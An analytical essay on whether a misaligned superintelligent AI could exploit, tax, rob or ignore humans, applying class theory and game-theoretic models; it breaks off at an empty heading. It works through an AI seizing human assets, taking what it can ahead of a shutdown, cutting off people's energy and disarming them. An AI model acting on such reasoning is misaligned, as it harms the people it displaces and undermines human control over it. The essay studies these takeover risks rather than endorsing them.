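# Could advanced AI systems become a class that exploits humans, and what would make humans cheap to exploit?

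## What would it mean for AI systems to be a class that exploits humans?

Highly capable AI systems may come to do most of the work people now do for a living, and economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how people would then fare. Some of them discuss this in terms of class. Just as lords lived off serfs and, on the Marxist account, employers live off workers, AI systems or the few people who own them might come to live off the rest of humanity.

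A feudal lord needed his serfs to bring in the harvest, but whoever controls a machine that does every job better and more cheaply than people would not need human labor. They may then have no reason to exploit people, or to feed them. Exploitation in the strict sense depends on human work staying valuable to somebody, so it is only one of several things that could go wrong.

### The actors

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting in the world, with little supervision. Coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code already do this when a programmer gives them a task. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task.

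A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. Economic models need a more precise definition, so in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) defines a misaligned superintelligence as one that gives zero weight to human welfare. Such a system is indifferent to humans, not malicious. In Thompson's example, a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible needs zinc, which humans own. It will buy the zinc or steal it, depending on which yields more paperclips. A system with almost any goal would face the same choice, since more resources make nearly every goal easier to reach. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

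Companies own today's AI systems and keep the income from them. The systems also follow their makers' instructions. Anthropic, for example, writes that it wants its model Claude to put the company's specific guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, though it adds that those guidelines should never conflict with the longer document on Claude's values. An agent that cuts a client's wage bill enriches the client and the agent's maker. If anyone exploits workers with such a system now, it is a firm or its shareholders. An AI system that held assets and used the proceeds for its own goals would be a different sort of exploiter, and a useful concept of exploitation has to cover both cases.

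### Needing people and not needing them

Philosophers do not agree on what exploitation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a long list of definitions, and some of them conflict. On Joel Feinberg's, one person can exploit another who comes to no harm and consents fully, while Munzer's requires serious harm. The account that suits the AI question best comes from the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in *Foundations of a Neo-Marxist Class Analysis*, because it separates gaining from people's work and gaining from keeping them out of the way. It has three conditions:

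- **Inverse welfare.** The material welfare of the gainers depends causally on the material deprivation of the losers.
- **Exclusion.** That dependence rests on shutting the losers out of certain productive resources, such as land or machines.
- **Appropriation.** Shutting them out pays because it lets the gainers take the fruits of the losers' labour.

A landowner with a landless farmhand meets all of these conditions. The farmhand has to work someone else's land, the owner keeps part of the crop, and the owner would be worse off if the farmhand had their own farm.

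When the other conditions of exploitation hold but appropriation is absent, Wright calls the result nonexploitative economic oppression. One group still gains by keeping another away from resources, but it has no use for the other group's effort. João Alexandre Peschanski (2012), in *Exploitation and Oppression in Erik Olin Wright's Social Theory*, quotes an earlier statement by Wright that such oppressors "would be happy if the oppressed simply disappeared". An exploiter would be ruined if that happened, because it depends on the other group's effort. Wright illustrates the contrast with European settlers' treatment of indigenous people in South Africa and in North America.

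Exploiters need the labour of the people they exploit, which gives those people a power that other oppressed people lack. Wright points out that human beings, being "conscious agents, not robots", always keep some control over how hard they work. Exploiters therefore spend money on supervision, surveillance and sanctions, or on winning consent. Wright also predicts that exploiters will try to persuade the exploited that the arrangement is good for them, while oppressors who need no labour only have to quiet their own consciences. An employer who can replace workers with robots no longer has to get effort out of people, and the workers lose the power that came from controlling it.

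Wright's conditions concern material welfare, and nobody knows whether AI systems have any, so the conditions need some adapting before they apply. Economic models do this by giving the system a payoff, so that a paperclip maximiser does better when it has more paperclips. This preserves the logic of the conditions but loses some of their moral content, since people object to exploitation partly because somebody lives well off it. Resources can also take the place of labour in the conditions. A system that needs a steady supply of zinc from human miners has a reason to keep the miners alive and working, much as a lord has with serfs. It loses that reason if it can seize the whole deposit and mine the zinc itself.

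It is also harder than it looks to establish that people are not needed. Peschanski cites Marx's reserve army, the unemployed who produce nothing for employers but are still useful to them. The usual reasoning is that workers ask for less when they can see others waiting for their jobs. The distinction should therefore be applied to a whole population, since some people might do no work for an AI-run economy and still serve it by keeping down the pay of those who do. Once nobody works, there is no pay to keep down, and the reserve army is no longer needed.

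### Roemer's withdrawal test

The economist John Roemer (1992), in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*, thought the traditional Marxist focus on boss and worker missed the source of the trouble, which for Roemer was the unfair distribution of productive assets. Roemer's definition works by imagining that a group leaves. Split society into a group S and everyone else, S′. S counts as exploited, and S′ as exploiting, if:

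1. S would be better off if it withdrew with its per-head share of society's alienable productive assets (things like land and machines, which can change hands, as skills cannot);
2. S′ would be worse off if it withdrew with its own per-head share;
3. S′ would be worse off if S withdrew with only the assets that S already has.

In a made-up economy, an AI system controls ten machines, each of which makes 10 units of goods a day if it has an operator. The system has one robot, which can operate one machine. Nine people live nearby. They own nothing, but each can produce 2 units a day from common land. The system hires all nine at 4 units a day each. The machines then make 100 units a day, of which the system pays 36 in wages and keeps 64. Later it acquires nine more robots at negligible cost and dismisses all nine people.

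| Units of goods per day | People operate nine machines | Robots operate all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's income | 4 | 2 |
| The AI system's income | 64 | 100 |
| Each person's income after leaving with nine machines | 10 | 10 |
| The AI system's income with its one-machine share | 10 | 10 |
| The AI system's income if the people leave with nothing | 10 | 100 |

While the people operate the machines, they are exploited by Roemer's test, because they would gain by leaving with a fair share, the system would lose if they did, and it would lose even if they left with nothing. They are also exploited under Wright's conditions, because each person makes 10 units and gets 4. After the robots arrive, the people would still gain by leaving with a fair share and the system would still lose, but it would lose nothing if they left with nothing. A strike by all nine, which would have lost the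 system 54 units a day before, would now have no effect on its output. The people no longer count as exploited on either definition, though they are half as well off as before.

So an end to exploitation can be bad for the people who were exploited. Whether the second situation is oppression in Wright's sense depends on whether the system's wealth comes at the people's expense. If it took the machines, or the land they stand on, from people who were using them, it is oppression. If it built the machines out of materials that nobody wanted, there may only be inequality, however severe. Telling these cases apart requires a judgment about justice. Roemer gives the example of Andrea, who has a big machine, and Bob, who has a small one. Bob could support himself on the small machine, but he earns the same living with less work by operating Andrea's, and Andrea lives off the profit. Roemer considers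 Bob exploited even though he chooses this arrangement and gains by it, but only because the example stipulates that the starting distribution was unjust.

The test is hard to apply to software because the result depends on how many individuals are counted. In the example, the AI system counted as one of ten. Suppose instead that it runs as 81 copies and each copy counts. There are now 90 individuals, and the nine people's fair share is one machine. One of them operates it and the other eight go back to the common land, where they average about 2.9 units each, less than the 4 they earn in wages. They would no longer gain by leaving, so the system would no longer count as an exploiter under the test, even though production in the factory is unchanged. If the system counts as property instead, it is one of the assets to divide, and the possible exploiter is its owner. The test doesn't determine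 whether to count the system as one individual, as many, or as property.

An older weakness concerns groups that have little to do with each other. Wright (1981), in *The Status of the Political in the Concept of Class Structure*, imagines two islands, one rich and one poor, that have no relations. The poor islanders would gain from an equal share of everything, so on Roemer's first two conditions alone the rich islanders exploit them. The condition about leaving with one's own assets rules this case out, since the rich island loses nothing if the poor one leaves. It does not rule out another of Wright's cases, in which healthy people support the disabled. The healthy would be better off leaving and the disabled would be worse off, so the definition counts the disabled as exploiters. Roemer's early remedy was to add that exploiters must stand in a relation of dominance to the exploited, and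 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Exploitation* mention further changes to the definition on this point after 1982.

Without such a clause, people who lived on transfers from an AI-run economy would count as exploiting the machines. Some writers take the possibility of humans exploiting AI seriously on other grounds. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imagined AI with a human-like mind. A company would sell or rent out AIs like Emma for their labour, without pay or free consent. This would be exploitation only if such a system has interests that count morally, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude has "some kind of consciousness or moral status".

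### Domination

Gaining from people's labour doesn't always go together with having power over them. Prison guards dominate prisoners, as Wright notes, without any class relation between them, and children live off their parents' labour without dominating them. Roemer showed in theory that a producer with many assets can gain labour from a poorer one through ordinary trade in goods, without either giving the other orders.

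Domination is power over others that they cannot check, whether or not anyone uses it. The idea that unused power can dominate comes from republican philosophers, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) sets out. A kind slaveholder still dominates the people he enslaves, because he could stop being kind at any time. By that standard, a superintelligence that fed and housed everybody, and that nobody could overrule, would dominate humanity without exploiting anyone.

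In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, Nicholas Vrousalis (2013) defines exploitation as domination for self-enrichment. In one of his examples, a person near the bottom of a deep pit is in danger from mudslides, whoever else is there. If someone higher up has a rope, the person below depends on them to throw it. Vrousalis thinks exploitation starts when the stronger party uses this kind of dependence to obtain the other's labour or its products. Humans could depend on a superintelligence in the same way for medicines or energy that only it can supply. If it asked for work in return, it would be exploiting them. If it ignored them, it would not be, though they might well prefer exploitation to being ignored.

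The disagreement with Roemer would matter in practice if an AI system acquired its assets fairly and then drove a very hard bargain with people who had no alternative. Roemer's reasoning gives those people no clear ground for complaint, since the assets were justly distributed. Vrousalis's definition still counts the bargain as exploitation, because it doesn't require background unfairness. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) treats exploitation and domination as separate ways in which an AI system can fail the people who deal with it. That separation seems more useful here, because it lets us treat a benevolent but unaccountable superintelligence as a problem of its own.

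There is also a dispute about who dominates the workers when software manages them. In some warehouses and delivery firms, software sets workloads and cuts the hours of workers who fall short, and the workers typically have no way to contest these decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard republican answer is that people use such systems to dominate other people, since only an agent that can act on its own beliefs and desires can dominate anyone. That answer works for scheduling software, but it would be harder to defend for an AI agent that had misaligned goals and controlled the payroll.

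### What makes a class

A class is a group whose members have the same relation to productive assets and so share interests. A single powerful AI system living off human labour would therefore exploit humans but would hardly be a class. To rule, the members of a class must also control productive assets and be able to act together.

For Wright, class relations are unequal rights and powers over productive resources, including the power to take the income from them, so a person who only collects machines is not a capitalist. An AI agent that runs a company's factory is not a capitalist either. It looks more like a manager, who on Wright's account occupies a contradictory class location because managers hire, fire and direct workers as owners do, but cannot sell the factory and spend the money. The owners can also dismiss managers, as they could switch off an AI agent. *Techno-Feudalism and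 the Rise of AGI* (2025) notes that Marx expected automation to abolish wage labour but did not foresee non-human agents in control of capital.

Wright, in *Foundations of Class Analysis in the Marxist Tradition*, allows that people can have effective and durable control of resources without a formal property right. AI systems could therefore reach an owner's position in practice without the legal power to hold property and make contracts, though *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) reports that some scholars would grant them that power.

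Wright also argued in 1981 that running production and collecting its proceeds do not stay in separate hands for long. If unions won complete control over how a factory works while private owners kept the profits, the owners could still block investment. Either the workers would go on to take the profits as well, or the owners would use their veto to get control back. By analogy, owners who leave every decision to AI agents seem less secure in their claim to the profits than their legal ownership implies. The analogy is only suggestive, because part of Wright's reasoning is that workers dislike toiling for someone else's benefit, and it is unclear what would correspond to that in a machine.

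The analogy between AI systems and a class is least certain on whether the systems could act together. Republican philosophers face a similar puzzle, because any group of strangers could in principle gang up on anyone, and that can hardly mean that everyone dominates everyone. One answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the political theorist Frank Lovett, is that a group dominates only if it has solved its coordination problems or is about to. Students in a lecture hall could throw out the professor, but none of them can count on the others to join in, whereas diners in an expensive restaurant can count on one another and the staff to remove a homeless man who walks in. Copies of one AI model might be more like the diners, since they are alike enough to reach the same conclusion without discussing it. But each copy may be working for a different customer, and misaligned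 systems with different goals would be rivals even if they held the same position in the economy, as a system that makes paperclips and one that makes staples would compete for the same zinc. The human owners of AI companies, by contrast, already have legal title and established ways of pursuing their interests jointly.

### Four possible outcomes

Whether the stronger party consists of AI systems or of their owners, its dealings with ordinary people could settle into any of four patterns.

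- **Trade.** The stronger party wants people's work or resources and pays for them on terms that people could turn down, because they have a decent outside option (the best they can get by refusing or leaving).
- **Exploitation.** It wants their work or resources and gets more out of them by keeping them in a weaker position.
- **Being left alone.** It wants nothing from them and takes no trouble over them, and they live on whatever they still hold.
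- **Containment.** It draws no value from them but regards them as a possible nuisance or threat, so it keeps them confined, watched or powerless as cheaply as it can.

Being left alone may be worse for people than some of the patterns that sound harsher. In the ten-machine economy, each person gets 2 units a day from the common land. If a person needs 3 to survive, neglect kills them without anybody intending it, and they have even less if the system fences off the land for more machines. Expropriation, the taking of property without consent or fair payment, can come before any of the other three patterns and strongly affects how bad they are. None of the four covers outright extinction, which Thompson describes as the conventional expectation for a misaligned superintelligence and sets out to dispute.

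The patterns can also occur together. A system that needs zinc might trade with the owner of a mine, exploit the miners, and ignore the next town, which has no zinc.

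## When does a stronger party trade with, tax, rob or ignore a weaker one?

Whether a stronger party trades with, taxes, robs or ignores a weaker one depends mostly on what it would gain from each. Thompson works this out for the zinc example in a 2025 paper, revised in June 2026, using four small games. In each game, a misaligned ASI wants zinc that people own. People's position gets weaker from one game to the next. Economists devised most of this reasoning for human cases such as warlords and armed caravans, and Thompson applies it with an ASI as the stronger player.

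### When humans can punish theft

In the first game the ASI either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, humans can accept the loss or punish the theft by taking the zinc back and then, for example, fining the ASI, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The ASI gains most from an unpunished theft, gains less from buying at the market price, and ends up worse off if humans punish the theft. Humans gain from trade and lose from theft, whether or not they punish it.

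Thompson works backwards from how the humans would respond to a theft. If punishing it would lose them less than the theft did, they will punish, so the ASI, foreseeing this, buys. If punishing would lose them more, they let the theft go, and the ASI steals. For example, if a punishment uses up 20 units, people would punish a theft of 30 units but not one of 10. Thompson accepts that people might therefore put up with some theft by AI systems, as societies put up with some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

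This gap may be more serious than it looks. An ASI could steal 10 units a hundred times without any single theft being worth punishing. To prevent that, people would have to punish early thefts at a loss to deter later ones, which has no use in a game played only once. The rest of the result is hard to dispute. A system whose goal is to make paperclips has as good a reason to avoid a fine as anyone who wants money, and it needs no goodwill toward people to obey the law.

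### When humans can move to a rival

Suppose next that the ASI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong ASIs control the neighbouring territories. People can move part of their zinc production from one territory to another. The game repeats every year, and the ASI now has a third choice, to skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. If it ever takes everything, they start moving out and never come back.

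Let S be what the ASI gets once by taking everything, s what it still gets each year after people have fled, T what it can skim each year, and E its gain from buying. Thompson assumes that S > T > s > E, so an ASI that nobody can punish never buys. It either takes S once and then gets s each year, or skims T every year. The choice depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain one year later is worth now. An ASI with δ near 1 is patient, so it skims.

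The idea that people can discipline whoever governs them by leaving comes from *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956), a paper about American suburbs. One family moves to a town for its schools and another for its municipal golf course, and their moves reveal what they want from local government. Tiebout assumed that people can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so no job ties them to a place. Few of these conditions might hold for people under an ASI. Miners, for example, can move to another territory but can't take the ore with them.

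Unlike Tiebout's towns, the rulers modeled in *Proprietary Public Finance* (Skaperdas 2011) go to war over their residents. Without any ruler, half the population turns to banditry, the other half spends much of its time guarding its goods, and output is 0.25 units per head. A single ruler who hires guards gets rid of the bandits and raises output to 0.4 units per head, but keeps the whole gain. When there are several rulers, they hire warriors to seize territory from each other. If setting up as a ruler takes no resources and fighting is effective enough, three-eighths of the population become warriors and output falls back to 0.25. Producers get 0.25 units each in all of these cases, so competition among rulers doesn't make them better off.

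The producers in that model can't choose whose territory they live in, but people in Thompson's game can. Skaperdas objects that a threat to punish someone forever is weak if the offender can apologise and ask to return to the old arrangement, and the same problem arises in Thompson's game. There, people would rather have the local ASI skim from them than move away. So if the ASI robbed them once and then went back to skimming, they would have a reason to stay, and an ASI that expected this would have less reason not to rob them.

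People's ability to leave is not a substitute for an ASI's patience, because an impatient ASI robs them in the first year whether or not they can leave afterwards. Leaving only limits what they lose later, and only if the rival they move to takes less.

### When humans have nowhere to go

The third game has one dominant ASI, or several that collude, so people can neither punish it nor escape. It may still gain more by leaving them some of what they have. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) traces this idea to Olson's reading about China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, but he also fought the roving bandits who plundered it, and most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves, so people have little reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles down, whom Olson called a stationary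 bandit, does better by taking a regular share, protecting his victims from other thieves, and building things that make them more productive.

Olson called such a ruler's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest. If he takes a third of everything they produce, he will keep spending on public works as long as each extra coin raises their income by more than three coins, because he receives a third of the increase. Olson compared him to a rancher who waters his cattle. The ruler also raises taxes until a further increase would shrink output so much that he would collect less.

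In Thompson's model, an ASI chooses each year whether to trade, tax or steal, and people have no moves. Taxing is still theft, but it leaves people enough that they keep producing. After a total theft, their output falls permanently because they see little point in making zinc for the ASI to take. S is again what the ASI gets by taking everything, T is now the yearly tax, and s is what it gets each year after a total theft.

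An ASI that taxes forever collects T now, then an amount worth δT to it today, then δ²T, and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). One that steals collects S now and s in every later year, which is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The same condition determines whether the ASI taxes or steals in the game with rivals. Suppose everything people have is worth 100 units to the ASI, taxing them yields 40 a year, and a robbed population yields 10 a year afterwards. The ASI then taxes if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 units and stealing 190. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110. A threshold of 0.67 is fairly low, since anyone who saves money at 5% interest is much more patient than that.

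The repeated game fills a gap in the earlier theory. The formal model Olson published with Martin McGuire in 1996 covers only one period, so, as Skaperdas points out, it contains no formal argument that a settled bandit is better than a roving one.

People who pay this tax are exploited in the strict sense, because the ASI lives off their work and would lose if they vanished. Thompson calls the ASI a rational autocrat and extends the argument to slavery, arguing that a patient owner wouldn't waste a productive slave. Such a ruler could still leave people worse off than they would be without one. In Skaperdas's model, producers get about 0.15 units each under a ruler who is better than bandits at taking their output, against 0.25 with no ruler. Moselle and Polak (2001), in *A Model of a Predatory State*, also find that a predatory state can leave people worse off than banditry or anarchy would.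 It may provide public goods, but it picks those that raise its revenue, and higher taxes can more than cancel the benefit.

Thompson suggests that an ASI might bind itself to limits, such as a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people would invest more and have more for it to tax. Olson doubted such promises from kings. No judge in an autocracy can overrule the autocrat, so subjects can never fully believe that he won't confiscate what they build.

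The argument also assumes that the ruler wants revenue. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Olson treats the bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which did not describe Stalin or Mao. A paperclip maximiser fits the assumption better than Mao did, since more zinc always helps it. But if a misaligned ASI had goals about people themselves, such as how they should live or what they should believe, the tax calculation would be of little help in predicting how it would treat them.

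### When the ASI has to pay in advance

In the last game, the ASI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many ASIs have insecure claims on the same people, so it has no future tax revenue to protect. Humans move first and decide whether to produce a large surplus of zinc or only enough for their own use. If they produce a surplus, the ASI steals it. If they produce only for themselves, there is too little to be worth stealing, and the ASI must either ignore them or pay now for zinc they will make later.

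If the ASI pays for the zinc in advance, it has to wait for delivery. It will do this when β ≥ I/E, where E is the value of the zinc deal to the ASI, I is the value of ignoring people and doing something else, and β is its discount factor over the wait. If the deal is worth 50 and the alternative 40, β must be at least 0.8. People deliver the zinc because the ASI would otherwise come back and seize what little they have. If β is below I/E, the ASI ignores them and they live at subsistence.

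Thompson takes this game from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which studies west central Africa in the late nineteenth century using the reports of about 20 European travellers. Caravans, commonly of 70 or 80 people, came inland to get ivory, rubber and beeswax from villages that were usually less well armed. The villagers didn't gather these goods until a caravan had paid for them, typically with things like cloth, tobacco and alcohol, which the villagers used up before anyone could take them back. The traveller Paul Pogge described traders who then waited months or years for delivery. Once a village owed a caravan goods, the caravan had a reason to keep the villagers alive and deter other caravans from robbing them.

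This worked only for goods that villagers could leave ungathered, which ruled out cattle and the slaves that some caravans came for. Leeson finds few mentions of credit in the first half of the century, when the slave trade mattered more, and many in the second half, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. That is decent evidence for the mechanism, though travellers' reports may well be patchier for the earlier period. Impatient caravans could still plunder villages with much of their wealth in people and livestock. These villages demanded tribute from the caravans that came to trade, which helped make up for what the others stole.

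An ASI would be only partly like a caravan. Rubber in the forest was safe from the caravans because they relied on villagers to collect it. An ASI with its own mining robots could dig the zinc itself, so people's refusal to dig wouldn't hinder it. Farmland, power stations and data centres are like the cattle, since their owners can't withhold them. People can withhold only work they haven't done yet, and this matters only if the ASI wants that work and can't easily force them to do it. Thompson's game doesn't include the option of forcing them.

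The payoffs are also odd, because Thompson describes human welfare as getting worse from game to game, yet in this one a patient ASI pays for the zinc and people get the same payoff label as when they could punish theft. Leeson is less optimistic about villages that face a single buyer, who could pay them only slightly more than they would get from subsistence without trade. Leeson's expectation seems the better guess if one ASI did all the buying.

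### When people produce less

S, T and s stay fixed in Thompson's calculation, but the haul includes both things that people make and land and equipment that machines could use after the people were gone. The distinction matters if human work loses its value, as an example with made-up numbers (not Thompson's) shows. Let p be human productivity as a fraction of its present level. Suppose 60 of the 100 units in the haul are land and equipment that machines can use without people, and everything else shrinks in proportion to p. Then S = 60 + 40p, T = 40p and s = 10p, and the lowest δ at which the ASI still taxes is 60/(60 + 30p).

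| Human productivity (p) | Haul (S) | Yearly tax (T) | Yearly take after theft (s) | Lowest δ at which the ASI taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 4 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By stealing, the ASI gains 60 units at once and gives up 30p units a year from then on. At p = 1, stealing leaves it worse off if it is even a little patient. At p = 0.1 it gives up 3 units a year, so it steals if it can earn more than 5% a year on the 60 units. At p = 0 it gives up nothing, and since δ is always below 1, even the most patient ASI takes the land.

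The figure of 60 is arbitrary, but any positive number would give the same last row. If everything in the haul were useless without people, S, T and s would all shrink together, the threshold would stay at 0.67, and people would eventually become too poor to be worth robbing. The assets that machines can use are what put people in danger as their work loses value.

The example is too optimistic for humans in one respect, because people have to eat before they can pay taxes. If they need a fifth of their present output to stay alive, nothing is left to tax once their productivity has fallen by four-fifths. An ASI could also tax some assets and seize others. In Olson's account, an autocrat who cares only about the coming year should seize any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. An ASI could apply the same test to each asset over a longer period, and it might seize the best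 sites for solar farms long before it stopped taxing the people around them.

Thompson expects human work to keep some value because of comparative advantage. An ASI that could mine zinc better than people can would still do better to leave the mining to them if its computing power were more useful for designing nanomachines. In the terms of the example, Thompson expects p to stay well above zero, and the protection depends on that expectation being right.

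### How patient would an ASI be?

Thompson thinks a future ASI is likely to be patient. Unlike humans, software can keep backups and has no natural lifespan, so most of an ASI's existence lies in the future and it should give the future great weight.

That is a reason for it to care about later years, but the δ in the formula also depends on how fast it can grow its resources. An ASI that could double its stock of machines every year would value a unit of zinc now as much as two units next year. Even if it didn't mind waiting, it would act as if δ were 0.5, which is below the threshold even when people are fully productive. Thompson's ASI can't invest what it steals, but a real one probably could, and the faster an AI-run economy grew, the more tempting it would be to take people's assets early.

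A backup protects an ASI's software but not its hold on a territory. If an ASI expects a one-in-three chance each year of losing control to a rival, its δ is at most 0.67 even if it is otherwise perfectly patient. At p = 0.5, a yearly risk of more than 20% would be enough to make it steal, and at p = 0.1, a risk of about 5%. Olson notes that kings and dictators with short horizons confiscated property, repudiated loans and debased the coinage, and that subjects had good reason to be sincere when they said "long live the king". By the same reasoning, a human threat to shut an ASI down gives it a reason to take what it can in the meantime if the threat is serious enough to worry it but too weak or slow to stop it.

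Patience can even make a ruler more predatory when rivals could take power. Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, models a ruling group that decides how much to spend on roads and other public works. These raise output, which the group shares in, but they also make it easier for outsiders to organise and take power. A group that looks further ahead worries more about losing power, so it may build less. A larger share of national income, which in Olson's theory makes a ruler less predatory, can also lead the group to build less once its power is worth fighting over. Robinson expects the worst behaviour where natural resources are rich and people have little education, because holding power is then very valuable and public works add little to output.

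An ASI that feared humans would be in much the same position. Computers and engineering schools would help people make more zinc, but also help them find a way to switch the ASI off. Wealth that machines can extract by themselves would correspond to Robinson's natural resources. The ASI might then keep people poor because it was planning for the long term.

Fear of other ASIs has a similar effect. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas 2000) shows that war can be the better choice, even for rivals who understand each other perfectly, if the winner gains a lasting advantage, and that war becomes more likely the more the rivals value the future. McBride and Skaperdas also find this, and add that lower wages make war more likely. ASIs with long horizons might therefore have good reason to take everything they can from the people under them now in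 order to win a war with each other. Thompson's argument for patience is strongest for a single ASI that has nothing to fear from anyone, but people would also have the least power over such an ASI.

Some AI safety researchers want to make AI systems deliberately short-sighted. A system that cares only about the near future has less reason to gather power or resist shutdown, since the benefits of both come later. Thompson warns that this could backfire, and the warning follows from the condition for taxing. A short-sighted system has a δ near 0, so the left-hand side, δ(S − s), is close to zero, while the right-hand side, S − T, is still a large gain today, so it would steal rather than tax. It would also turn down the credit deal, because it wouldn't wait for the zinc.

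The warning applies to a system that is already too strong to punish. In the first game δ doesn't appear, and a short-sighted system obeys the law as long as punishment follows quickly (a fine that arrives years later would hardly bother it). The researchers hope that such a system will see no point in the long work of gaining power, and so will never become too strong to punish. Short-sightedness might well make a takeover less likely but its aftermath worse. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely a short-sighted system is to end up in power anyway, for example because somebody hands it control. Thompson doesn't estimate that likelihood.

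### When the ASI needs nothing from people

In all four games the ASI wants something that people have or make. In the conclusion, Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient ASI, which would have little reason to steal but might do great harm as a side effect, for example by polluting the air. Thompson argues that people could pay it to stop, drawing on the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that polluters and their victims can strike a bargain if the costs of bargaining are low enough. The worse the harm, the more people would be willing to pay, so Thompson thinks that even an indifferent ASI may have a reason to treat people well.

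But it is hard to see what people would pay with. Greater harm makes them more willing to pay, but it doesn't give them anything more that the ASI wants. Money is useless to an ASI that can make everything it needs, because money is a claim on things that other people make. If the ASI wants something people have, such as land or zinc, then it isn't self-sufficient, and it has the same choice between buying, taxing and stealing as before. A bribe has to be something the ASI wants, can't simply take and can't produce more cheaply itself.

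The argument works best in a middle case. Suppose that filtering its smoke would take 1 unit of the ASI's resources a year, and that people can offer it 2 units' worth of some service it would rather not do itself. It would install the filters in exchange, even if the smoke was killing millions of people and the service was trivial. People's safety would then depend on still having some small service to sell, and on the ASI not finding a cheaper source of it.

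Even a fully self-sufficient ASI might want people not to sabotage it. They could offer to leave its factories alone if it filtered the smoke. That offer is worth something only if they can do damage, which means they still have some of the power to punish that they had in the first game. The ASI would also compare the yearly cost of the filters with the cost of permanently disarming people.

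## What would human work be worth to AI systems?

In Thompson's games, a patient ASI keeps people alive and producing because it gains from their work. Thompson expects those gains to continue because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in something if it gives up less of other things to make it than other producers do. David Ricardo used the idea two centuries ago to explain why a country that makes everything less efficiently than its neighbours can still sell to them.

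Suppose that in an hour, an AI system running on one computer can do 100 units of research or write 20 reports, while a person can do 1 unit of research or write 4 reports. The AI is better at both jobs.

| | AI system | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Research per hour | 100 | 1 |
| Reports per hour | 20 | 4 |
| Research given up to write one report | 5 | 0.25 |

Both sides gain if the AI gives between 0.25 and 5 units of research for each report. At 2 units per report, a person who writes four reports in an hour gets 8 units of research, compared with the 1 unit they could do themselves in that time. The AI gives 8 units and saves the 12 minutes it would have spent writing the reports, in which it can do 20 units. Getting better at research would give the AI more reason to trade. If it could do 100,000 units an hour, writing one report itself would take time in which it could do 5,000 units.

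In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use this reasoning to argue that people and misaligned AI systems could live by trading with each other for a long time, provided the law lets AI systems own property and make contracts. Their example is an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It does everything better than people, including looking after its own servers. But there are infinitely many primes, so any capacity it uses to steer a repair robot is capacity it can't use to find more of them. It would do better to hire people to look after the servers and pay them with something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein think people could become immensely wealthy this way.

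An AI system can run copies of itself side by side, so it isn't short of time the way people are. Salib and Goldstein ask what it would be short of instead. If it is short of chips, the argument for trading with people holds, because people don't need chips to live. The AI keeps its chips for finding primes and pays people with energy or goods that it can spare. If it is short of energy, the argument fails, because people need energy too and the AI can do the same job with less of it. Its best plan would then be to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

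The chip shortage looks like the more temporary condition. Factories can make more chips, using energy, minerals and land. An AI system that was short of chips would have an obvious reason to use its spare energy to make more, and it would probably keep going until energy was scarce too.

### The cost of a copy

Salib and Goldstein also give a human example. Alice, a lawyer, bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because half an hour away from her clients would cost her $500.

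If Alice can instead rent a copy of herself for $100 an hour, the copy can do the tax return for $50. Betty can still have the job, but only if she charges $50 or less, and it no longer matters how much Alice earns from her clients. Comparative advantage still holds, but copying has changed the most that anyone will pay for Betty's hour.

In general, if running one more copy of an AI costs r an hour, and in that hour the copy produces a while a person produces h, nobody who can rent the copy will pay the person more than

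r × h/a.

In the earlier example, a person writes 4 reports to the AI's 20, so the cap is a fifth of r. If another copy costs $100 an hour, a person can earn up to $20 an hour. If it costs $10, they can earn up to $2. If their upkeep (what it costs to keep them alive and able to work) is $3 for each hour they work, the $2 wage won't support them, although both sides still gain from the trade.

The cost of running a copy is falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a cap of $100 an hour would fall below $8 after one year and to about 60 cents after two. Benchmarks are easier to automate than jobs, so this rate applies only to work that AI can already do to the standard an employer wants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief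 executive, accepts the argument from comparative advantage for the short term, but in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says it will stop applying once AI is "so broadly effective and so cheap".

### Restrepo's model

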